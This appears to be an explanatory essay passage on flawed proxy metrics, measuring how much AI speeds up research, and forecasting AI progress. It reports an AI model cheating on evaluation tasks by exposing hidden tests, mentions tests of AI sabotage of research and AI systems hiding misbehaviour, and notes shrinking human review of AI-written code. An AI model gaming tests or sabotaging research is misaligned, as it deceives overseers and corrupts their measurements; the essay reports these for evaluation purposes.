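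*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI developers to people who write contracts, since both must turn their intentions into rules that leave things out. In both cases, a weaker reward limits the damage a proxy can do without making it a better proxy. The comparison is limited, though, because a weak bonus works only if the researcher has other reasons to do good work. The closest equivalent for a language model is its behaviour before optimisation, which developers can preserve by penalising departures from it. In the reinforcement learning that Gao and colleagues tested, this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It did not raise the gold score the model reached at a given distance from its original behaviour, although they warn that this could depend on their settings.

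### Ways to protect a measure

Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, reviews ways to make measures harder to exploit. He supports them mainly with argument and examples, so the paper gives little evidence of how well each one works. The model helps show what each can do.

Keeping a measure secret works when people still know the goal. Pupils who know the subject of an exam but not the questions have to study the subject. But secrets leak, and people can work out a hidden measure from who gets rewarded. Manheim therefore recommends using a secret measure once and then replacing it, as schools do with exam questions.

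Randomisation can protect several features even if only one is measured. Suppose the website's owners announce that they will pay its managers according to one of the four features, chosen at random at the end of the year. The expected payment depends equally on all four, so managers who maximise it will behave as though the owners were measuring all of them. In the example, they would reach a total of 20, compared with 10 if revenue were the only measure. But people may find it unfair that their pay depends on a lottery, and the draw can include only measurable features.

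Choosing the measure after the work is finished also prevents people from aiming at it, but this conflicts with the advice to fix indicators before seeing results. A funder can resolve the conflict with a lottery, publishing the list of measures and the chance of each in advance, then holding the draw once the work is done. Manheim similarly suggests that the evaluator commit beforehand to how the random choice will be made.

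Rotating measures can work if the funder switches at the right moment. When the laboratory in Neth's example has reached x = 4 and y = 2, the resources needed for a little more volume could produce four times as much additional care, so the funder should start rewarding care. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a version of this strategy leads to the best possible state. At each step, the proxy covers the features on which extra resources would do the most and the least good, and the agent holds all the others constant. Neth objects that a funder able to identify these features would already know most of what the proxy was meant to save it from measuring. A fixed timetable requires less knowledge, but laboratories that know care will count only next year have a reason to neglect it this year.

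A funder can also require adequate results on every measure instead of rewarding the highest. If it sets the minimum for y at 3, a laboratory that maximises x will finish with a total of 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. If it sets the minimum at 1, the total will be only 5.17, because the laboratory will let y fall to the minimum. Manheim describes something similar in aviation, where regulators limit how long flight crews can work. Once airlines had to record the hours, they tried to keep crews as close to the limit as possible, and crews may now be more tired than before.

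Capping the reward is gentler. If the funder pays the laboratory for reaching x = 3.5 but pays nothing more for going further, the laboratory can earn the full payment and still keep y at 3. But people can become complacent once they reach the cap, and those about to miss it may still feel pressure to cheat.

Adding measures helps least when people can exploit them all in the same way. Manheim's example is a school that tests more subjects to learn more about what its pupils know. Pupils who cheat on the existing tests can cheat just as easily on the new ones, which also take up teaching time. Before adding a measure, an evaluator should ask how somebody could raise their score on it without doing better work, and whether the same trick already works on the existing measures.

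All these methods leave some features unmeasured, so Neth suggests pursuing a proxy only until the target seems to be getting worse. The funder needs to know only whether the target is rising or falling, not its value. For the laboratory that starts at 3 and 3, stopping at the right moment would preserve a total of 6.58. But false results can take years to be discovered, and by then the laboratory may be far past the peak. The target can also fall for unrelated reasons, such as a cut in public funding, and the funder might abandon a reward that was working.

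To notice a decline soon enough, the funder needs some evidence that nobody has a reason to distort. It could pay outside scientists to repeat a few randomly chosen experiments each year and keep the results out of its funding decisions, but that separation is hard to maintain. Manheim describes a reading check for young pupils in the United Kingdom that was designed and validated to find children at risk of falling behind, but was soon used to grade their teachers.

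## Measuring how much AI speeds up research

AI companies now publish figures on how much their systems speed up their research, and the figures differ even within one company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March 2026 poll, the company's research staff estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much. Yet in August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic did not believe that its research was moving even twice as fast as it would without AI.

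The speedup from AI is the difference between the pace of research with AI and the pace without it. At a company where everyone uses AI, nobody can observe the pace without it, so every measure of the speedup is a proxy.

### Fourteen metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for AI research and development (R&D). They track how much of the work AI does, how fast AI is progressing, and whether people can still understand and control the process.

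Five of the metrics come from experiments: AI systems' scores on research tasks, comparisons of people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same tasks, tests of whether a company's safeguards catch an AI system told to sabotage the company's research, tests for misaligned behaviour, and the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score. Experimenters can control the conditions, so the comparisons can isolate what AI contributes. But test tasks are shorter and clearer than real research, and telling an AI system to sabotage an experiment doesn't show how often it would do so unprompted. The computing metric tracks progress more directly, but it can't separate AI's contribution from that of better data or larger training runs.

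Two metrics come from surveys. Staff estimate how much AI speeds up their work, and they describe its role in important decisions, such as whether to start a large training run. Surveys can capture things that logs don't record, such as whether a manager simply adopted an AI system's recommendation. But people judge their own speed poorly. They may also stop mentioning a task once AI has taken it over, because they no longer think of it as part of their job.

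Three more measures use operational records of how researchers spend their time, how many defects turn up in AI-generated work, and how often AI systems try to subvert real research. These records cover ordinary work rather than tests, but a defect or incident is counted only if somebody notices it. A company will therefore look worse if it searches harder, and better if its AI systems hide their misbehaviour well.

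The last four measures use organisational data: the number of researchers and the spread of their performance, the division of computing power between activities, computing's share of R&D spending, and the list of actions AI systems may take without human approval. Companies already hold most of this information, but it is only loosely related to automation. For example, headcount can rise as AI makes each researcher more valuable, and written permissions may not match what people do.

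Chan and colleagues argue that the metrics are most useful together because each can make up for another's weaknesses. For example, if computing's share of spending rises, AI may be doing more of the research, or the company may be training larger models. How the company divides its computing power helps to distinguish these explanations, since the first would increase the computing used to run AI systems inside the company and the second would increase the computing used for training.

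Using several measures helps when their errors have separate causes. But companies would collect most of the 14 metrics themselves, and their interests could bias many of them at once. A company might exaggerate automation to impress customers or, as Chan and colleagues suggest, understate it for fear of government intervention. They recommend that outside organisations check the results or collect some of the data.

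### Code written by AI

The most widely quoted figures measure activity. Chan and colleagues cite a statement by Google's parent company, Alphabet, that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged into the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Both companies reported their own figures, and the result depends on which code is counted. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code.

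AI's share of code can rise because it writes code that people would otherwise have written or code that nobody would have written. Anthropic's figures suggest that much of Claude's code is the second kind. If engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is still 1.6 times the entire 2024 output. Engineers are unlikely to be typing that much, since Anthropic describes them as mostly directing and reviewing, so its tracking probably misses some of Claude's code, as the company acknowledges. Even at 80%, Claude writes far more code than the engineers merged in 2024. The value of the additional code is unknown, and Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

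The staff estimate of a fourfold gain is the median answer from 130 employees, who were asked to compare their output with what they would have produced without AI on the same kinds of projects. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, reviewed a similar survey from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

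### Pull requests at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. The official measure was merged *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which other engineers usually review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

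The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, and they attribute the rest of the rise to changes that affected everyone.

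The smaller figure is better evidence about AI, but it is still uncertain. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and they may have used AI more because they were getting more done. The comparison may also remove part of AI's effect, because use rose across the whole company in early 2026. Two other statistical methods put the average gain from adoption at only 14% and 18%, and neither result was significant at the 5% level.

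The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the gains began when each developer adopted AI, not when the target was announced. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. Pull requests that fixed bugs increased even more than those that added features, but He and colleagues lacked the records to tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

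The count also did not reflect a change in how the company checked its code. The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while automated review spread to 84%. For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, about 11 had no human review. On these figures, it now handles 310, and about 99 have none.

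He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. For example, the company did not have to reverse a larger share of its changes. But such measures can miss faults that take years to cause trouble, and the company was close to an ideal setting, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. He and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined human review in 2,135 public code repositories from AI developers and organisations with AI projects. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use. Their review rate was typically about 8 percentage points below the 80% rate for other pull requests, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific accounts may have caused it. The rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators",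 the paper's term for the accounts with the strongest signs of automation. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the AI tools were in use, so AI can't explain the whole difference. AI use that leaves no trace would also blur the comparison between pull requests made with and without AI.

### Trials with developers

Randomised trials avoid the problem of developers choosing when to use AI. In METR's first trial, published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed they had saved 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

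The slowdown is now out of date, because the trial used tools from early 2025. It may also have depended on the setting. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by about 44% in newer repositories but by only 12% in those created before 2022, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. The developers also misjudged their own speed, which is still a concern for any staff survey, though people may have become better judges with practice.

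METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less, but both results were consistent with no effect. METR considered the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it.

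Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them but doesn't speed up the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will measure no saving. METR therefore thought the real speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. Its method had become less accurate because AI had become more useful, even though nobody was trying to influence the result. A trial now needs either participants who will accept tasks before they know whether they can use AI, or a comparison between older and newer tools.

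### Releases and downloads

Software has to reach users before it can help them. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads showed no corresponding increase.

At the top of that range, developers were doing 2.8 times as much coding and making 1.3 times as many releases, so each release took about 2.2 times as much coding. Each release may have contained more improvements, or work that AI did not speed up, such as testing and deciding what to build, may have held developers back. Some of the new code may also not have been released yet. If delay explains the gap, releases should catch up with coding over the next year or so, but the gap should remain if other work is the bottleneck.

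The extra releases may have been useful even though total downloads stayed flat. Users have limited time, so better software may replace other software without raising the total. Downloads are a closer proxy for usefulness than lines of code, but they also measure demand.

### Research judged by its original authors

A research project can fail even if all its code works. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents could not look up the answers, and the papers' authors graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

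Kirgis and colleagues chose this method because ordinary peer review is noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and further credit for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, including searching the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the experiments poorly justified and the writing hard to follow, although each paper contained minor findings that interested them.

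The agents began with hypotheses similar to the human authors' but abandoned them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

The authors knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, so they were not neutral judges. Two papers are also a very small sample. But a second test on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar failures. Before the experiment, most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The agents therefore showed more engineering skill than most of them expected, but poor research judgement. Developers have since released stronger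 models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

How much this matters for the speed of AI research depends on how often progress needs such judgement. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers enlarging a system, finding what breaks and fixing it. AI is already very good at some of this work. In one of the company's standard tests, a model has to make a small training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended.

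Anthropic also tested models' judgement by asking them to suggest a next step at 129 moments chosen because a researcher had gone off course. A Claude model that could see how the session had ended preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the judge would prefer the best model's suggestions about 42% of the time overall. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore better evidence than the 64% alone, though it still depends on one Claude model judging others.

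### AI-led work and the pace of progress

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as running from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

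Anthropic put 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The company's own models made these ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. A newer model might rate the same work differently, so the company should have each new rating model rescore some of the February records.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done, although Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. Suppose a team completes 100 tasks a month without AI, then has AI lead 35 extra tasks that it would otherwise have skipped. AI now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, but the original 100 take as long as before. Anthropic reports that its staff use Claude for work that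 would not otherwise have happened, such as long-delayed repairs. If the extra tasks are minor, research may hardly speed up.

This is why the index is compatible with the company's statement, also from August, that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. That statement is self-reported too, and it depends on the company's judgement of what would have happened without AI. It is more believable than the higher figures in one respect, since a company that sells AI has little commercial reason to understate what its product can do, though it might do so if it wants to avoid regulation.

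### How the results fit together

An increase in one part of a project can have a small effect on the whole. Programmers know this as *Amdahl's law*. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes the coding eight times as fast but creates more work to check:

| Stage | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions and designing experiments | 20 | 20 |
| Writing code | 40 | 5 |
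| Waiting for experiments to run | 25 | 25 |
| Checking and interpreting results | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 70 |

The project is only 1.4 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would still last 65 days. The team could truthfully report that AI wrote nearly all its code and made coding eight times as fast, even though its research as a whole sped up far less.

The same reasoning applies to most of the evidence. METR timed single tasks, He and colleagues counted changes to code, and Demirer, Musolff and Yang counted releases. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did well at the stages that AI has made easy and badly at those that still depend on judgement. The staff's fourfold estimate is harder to reconcile with a research pace that has not doubled. The staff may have left out the time they spend waiting for experiments, but some of them probably overestimated their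 gains, as the developers in METR's study did.

The gains generally look smaller the closer a measure is to finished research. This pattern is suggestive, but the studies cover different people, dates and tools, so they can't show how much of the gain is lost at each stage. A single company could find out by following the same projects from the first line of code to the final result.

Anthropic's code share, lines of code, staff poll and automation index all suggest that research is getting faster, but they should not count as four independent pieces of evidence. They come from one company, and all of them would rise if its staff used Claude more, even if research got no faster. The studies of pull requests, developers, releases and agent-written papers come from outside researchers and have different main weaknesses. Together they give good evidence that AI now speeds up much of the coding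 and engineering, but much weaker evidence about research as a whole.

Chan and colleagues warn that the relation may also change suddenly. If AI does everything in a project except one slow step, automating that step would barely change a measure of how much work AI does but could greatly speed up the project. In the example, choosing questions, running experiments and checking results take 65 of the remaining 70 days, so a company that tracked only its coding would miss any improvement in those stages.

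Governments that want to act on these figures will need exact definitions. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models mostly drafted under human direction, suggests that planners should revise their assumptions if AI "substantially" automates more than 50% of AI research. At Anthropic, the share is over 90% if AL3 counts as substantial and 26% if only AL4 does. Planners should choose the level before they see the next figures, and have somebody outside the company rate a sample of the work. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data comparable to what its employees have, which would make such a check possible.

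## Forecasting AI progress from several indicators

Planners who choose a threshold for AI progress also need to know when AI is likely to reach it. To predict the date of an event from an indicator, a forecaster extends the indicator's trend, picks the value at which the event will happen, and assumes that the link between the indicator and the event will hold until then. Suppose the best AI systems can do programming tasks that take a person 8 hours, and this length doubles every four months. If AI can replace a company's programmers once it can do tasks that take one working month, or about 167 hours, it will reach that threshold after 4.4 doublings, in about 18 months. If the tasks have to take ten working years, it will need 11.3 doublings, or about 45 months. Measuring the trend more accurately would not help the forecaster choose between these thresholds. Both may be wrong, because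 replacing programmers may depend on something other than task length.

Forecasters also predict different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when an AI capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used and when it measurably affects society. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

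### Time horizons

The indicator in the example is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation estimates it. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

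p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where p(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, H is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a system with a 50% horizon of 8 hours has an 80% horizon of 2 hours.

An 8-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 8 hours. AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster, so the horizon does not mean that the system can work alone for 8 hours. It also does not mean that the system can do half of all 8-hour jobs, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. The people whose times were used were new to the material, like a contractor on the first day, so someone who knew the project would have needed less time.

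The trend depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and measured 14 AI systems again. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The trend also depends on the starting date. With the new tasks, the doubling time was 196 days for the series since 2019 but 89 days for systems released since 2024. Four more doublings would take 26 months at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and estimated the times for the others. By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

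In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test, or using a forbidden method, instead of solving the task. In one case, the model's interim submissions contained code that exposed information about hidden tests. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

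| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

If cheating counts as failure, the estimate shows what the model achieved within the rules, but the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out makes the estimate too high if the model cheated mostly on tasks it could not otherwise solve, because this removes likely failures. It also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most at this level.

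The highest figure is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, which is a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That was a sensible way to reach a decision about risk, but nobody can cite the conclusion as evidence that the trend has continued, because METR partly assumed that it had.

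### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An index that draws on many benchmarks depends less on the faults of any one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts AI models on a single scale using 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It borrows its method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

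expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores alone, without using release dates or computing power. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. At 170, the expected scores are 88% and 99%. ARC-AGI can then no longer separate good models from better ones, so harder benchmarks are needed. Epoch AI can place a new benchmark on the scale using models tested on both it and older ones.

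Epoch AI set the scale of the index arbitrarily, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a rise of 15 points a year does not correspond to a fixed gain in usefulness. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the method to forecast capabilities and to detect sudden accelerations. But if developers train their models mainly on tasks that a program can grade, scores on most of the 41 benchmarks may rise together while other abilities lag.

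Forecasters sometimes convert the index into time horizons. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which matches METR's recent trend. The rule comes from models that METR had already measured, so the match does not independently confirm that trend. The conversion also assumes that the rule still holds for newer models, which a forecaster would want to check.

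### Three routes to one date

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. It forecasts when AI will reach the *Automated Coder* milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

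The AI Futures Project at first relied on time horizons, but its members disagreed about which horizon would mark the milestone and whether the horizon would grow faster than exponentially. In August 2026, the group added two more *anchors*, or ways of estimating how far AI is from the milestone. These are coding uplift (how many times faster engineers work with AI) and the revenue of the leading AI company.

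For uplift, the simplest version of the forecast assumes that the extra speed, u − 1, grows exponentially. If it doubles every D months and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of U, the wait is

D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. The table shows what happens when one of them changes:

| Assumptions | Months to an Automated Coder |
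|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
| Threshold of 32, the full model's median | 25 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, based on Anthropic's staff surveys | 15 |
| Present uplift of 4, the average in Anthropic's April survey | 13 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 44 |

The forecast depends little on the threshold, which is an advantage over using time horizons. However, it is sensitive to the estimate of present uplift, which is hard to measure.

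The doubling time is also less reliable than it looks, because it rests on two Anthropic surveys taken about seven months apart. The reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4, but the first figure is the median for 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean. The AI Futures Project argues that exaggeration by staff does not affect the doubling time unless it has grown. That is true if staff overstate their extra speed (the uplift minus 1) by a constant factor. But if they always add 0.2 to the true uplift, the true figures would be 1.05 and 3.8, and the extra speed would have grown 56-fold instead of 12-fold.

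The group found that revenue had grown tenfold with every 15-point rise in ECI, and it guessed what revenue would accompany an Automated Coder. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the twelve months to August 2026. Revenue is easier to verify than uplift, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to its customers.

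Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors "independently" gave similar dates. He had guessed the inputs before the group calculated the results. The group acknowledges that its members may still have favoured inputs that fitted their existing views, and that Eli Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs.

The three measures have different weaknesses. Cheating distorts time horizons, staff optimism distorts uplift, and demand distorts revenue. But the group feeds all three into one model of how computing power and software improve, so if growth in computing power slows, all three dates will be too early. By the earlier formula for correlated error, three anchors whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 provide only as much information as 1.25 independent ones. Their agreement is decent evidence that no single measure is responsible for the date, but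 much weaker evidence that the date is right.

Kokotajlo cites a fourth estimate, that an Automated Coder will arrive in mid-2027 if events keep moving at 75% of the speed in *AI 2027*, or in early 2028 at 60%. This estimate also depends on the group's views, because its members wrote the scenario and graded it, partly using their own estimates of uplift.

### Several readings of 2026

Public ECI scores show steady progress. GPT-5, released in August 2025, defines 150 on the scale, and Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. The gain is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 a year of the preceding period. These scores give little sign that progress in the best public models is accelerating.

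In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal data, including results from models that Anthropic had not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main result, which is that models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on Anthropic's own benchmark index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI-assisted research probably explained most of the speedup, but Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report. METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. The result is therefore stronger evidence of acceleration at Anthropic than across the industry.

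The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that new models were above the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. A planner responsible for computer security should give this result more weight than the ECI, because the tasks measure the relevant skill. The result is poor evidence about skills such as choosing a research question, where no program can check the answer.

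For most of the year, time horizons could not show how quickly AI was improving, because the best models had reached the limit of METR's tasks. In September, METR (2026) used five separate tasks to test Claude Opus 5.5, including one on training a small language model quickly and one on judging conceptual arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new results in November. METR had added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

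Naam argues that time horizons also exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary programming and research. Using figures from OpenAI and Google on their staff's use of AI, he estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap comes from how people measure task length, since an expert who knows a project may finish up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. If the full factor of ten applied, the gap at OpenAI would shrink from a factor of 33 to about 3.

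A constant gap between the benchmark and real work would only delay a forecast. If the horizon doubles every four months, even a 33-fold gap adds only 20 months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because the horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If so, the benchmark is becoming a worse proxy for real work. But the evidence covers only a few months, and staff may give harder work to models they trust more, which would hold down the success rate even as the models improved.

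Business adoption has grown slowly. In *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. The adoption rate measures deployment, so it can't be used to confirm or refute claims about what the best models can do. Sarma and colleagues note that American factories took two to four decades to become more productive after they began adopting electricity. The adoption rate also counts a firm that uses AI once a week the same as one that depends on it, which may be one reason OpenAI's revenue tripled while the share of firms using AI rose only slightly.

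Together, these series suggest that AI improved quickly at work a program can check, was much weaker at work people have to judge, and spread slowly through businesses. A forecast of automated cyberattacks should rest mainly on the progress in work a program can check, and a forecast of unemployment mainly on how fast businesses adopt AI.

### Experts and crowds

Surveys and forecasting websites ask people directly for a date and let them choose their own evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median AI expert gave 2050 for AGI. The median superforecaster, meaning someone with an excellent record on short-term questions, gave 2047. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. In July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines public forecasts, was October 2032.

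Part of this gap comes from definitions. The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Metaculus needs criteria that someone can check, which Sarma and colleagues think usually makes the definition easier to meet. Wording has a large effect even within one survey. In 2023, AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

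Most of these forecasts have moved earlier. The Metaculus median went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and the researchers' date went from 2060 to 2047 in a year. Sarma and colleagues regard such shifts as a stronger signal because they appear in several independent methods. But the people who answer surveys, bet on websites and build models follow much of the same news, so their errors are probably correlated. Repeated shifts in one direction also suggest that forecasters respond too slowly, because if they expect to choose an earlier date next year, they already have a reason to choose it now.

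Some forecasts have underestimated AI progress, and others have overestimated it. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is about 2, though its range begins at 1.3. The *AI 2027* scenario was too fast. By the AI Futures Project's own grading, events have moved at 70% to 90% of its speed, and China has not merged its AI projects as the scenario predicted. Lifland's group had an earlier model that predicted a superhuman coder by December 2028. His own judgement, which allowed for unknown errors, was 2030, and he now thinks that is closer to the truth.

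### Combining forecasters who share information

Suppose two forecasters each think there is a 67% chance, or odds of 2 to 1, that an Automated Coder will exist by 2029. The right combined forecast depends on why they agree. Suppose the public evidence alone supports odds of 1 to 1, and each forecaster has doubled them because of private information, such as what they saw while working at an AI company. If their information is independent, someone who had both pieces would double the odds twice, to 4 to 1, or 80%, so the average of the two forecasts is too low. If both are relying on the same piece of information, 67% is correct.

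When the private information is independent, the combined odds are

s × (o₁/s) × (o₂/s) × …

where s is the odds on the shared evidence and o₁, o₂ and so on are the forecasters' final odds. Treating the whole forecasts as independent would count the shared evidence twice. Suppose the odds were 1 to 4 before anyone saw the public evidence. Each forecaster has then multiplied them by 8, and multiplying by 8 twice gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94%.

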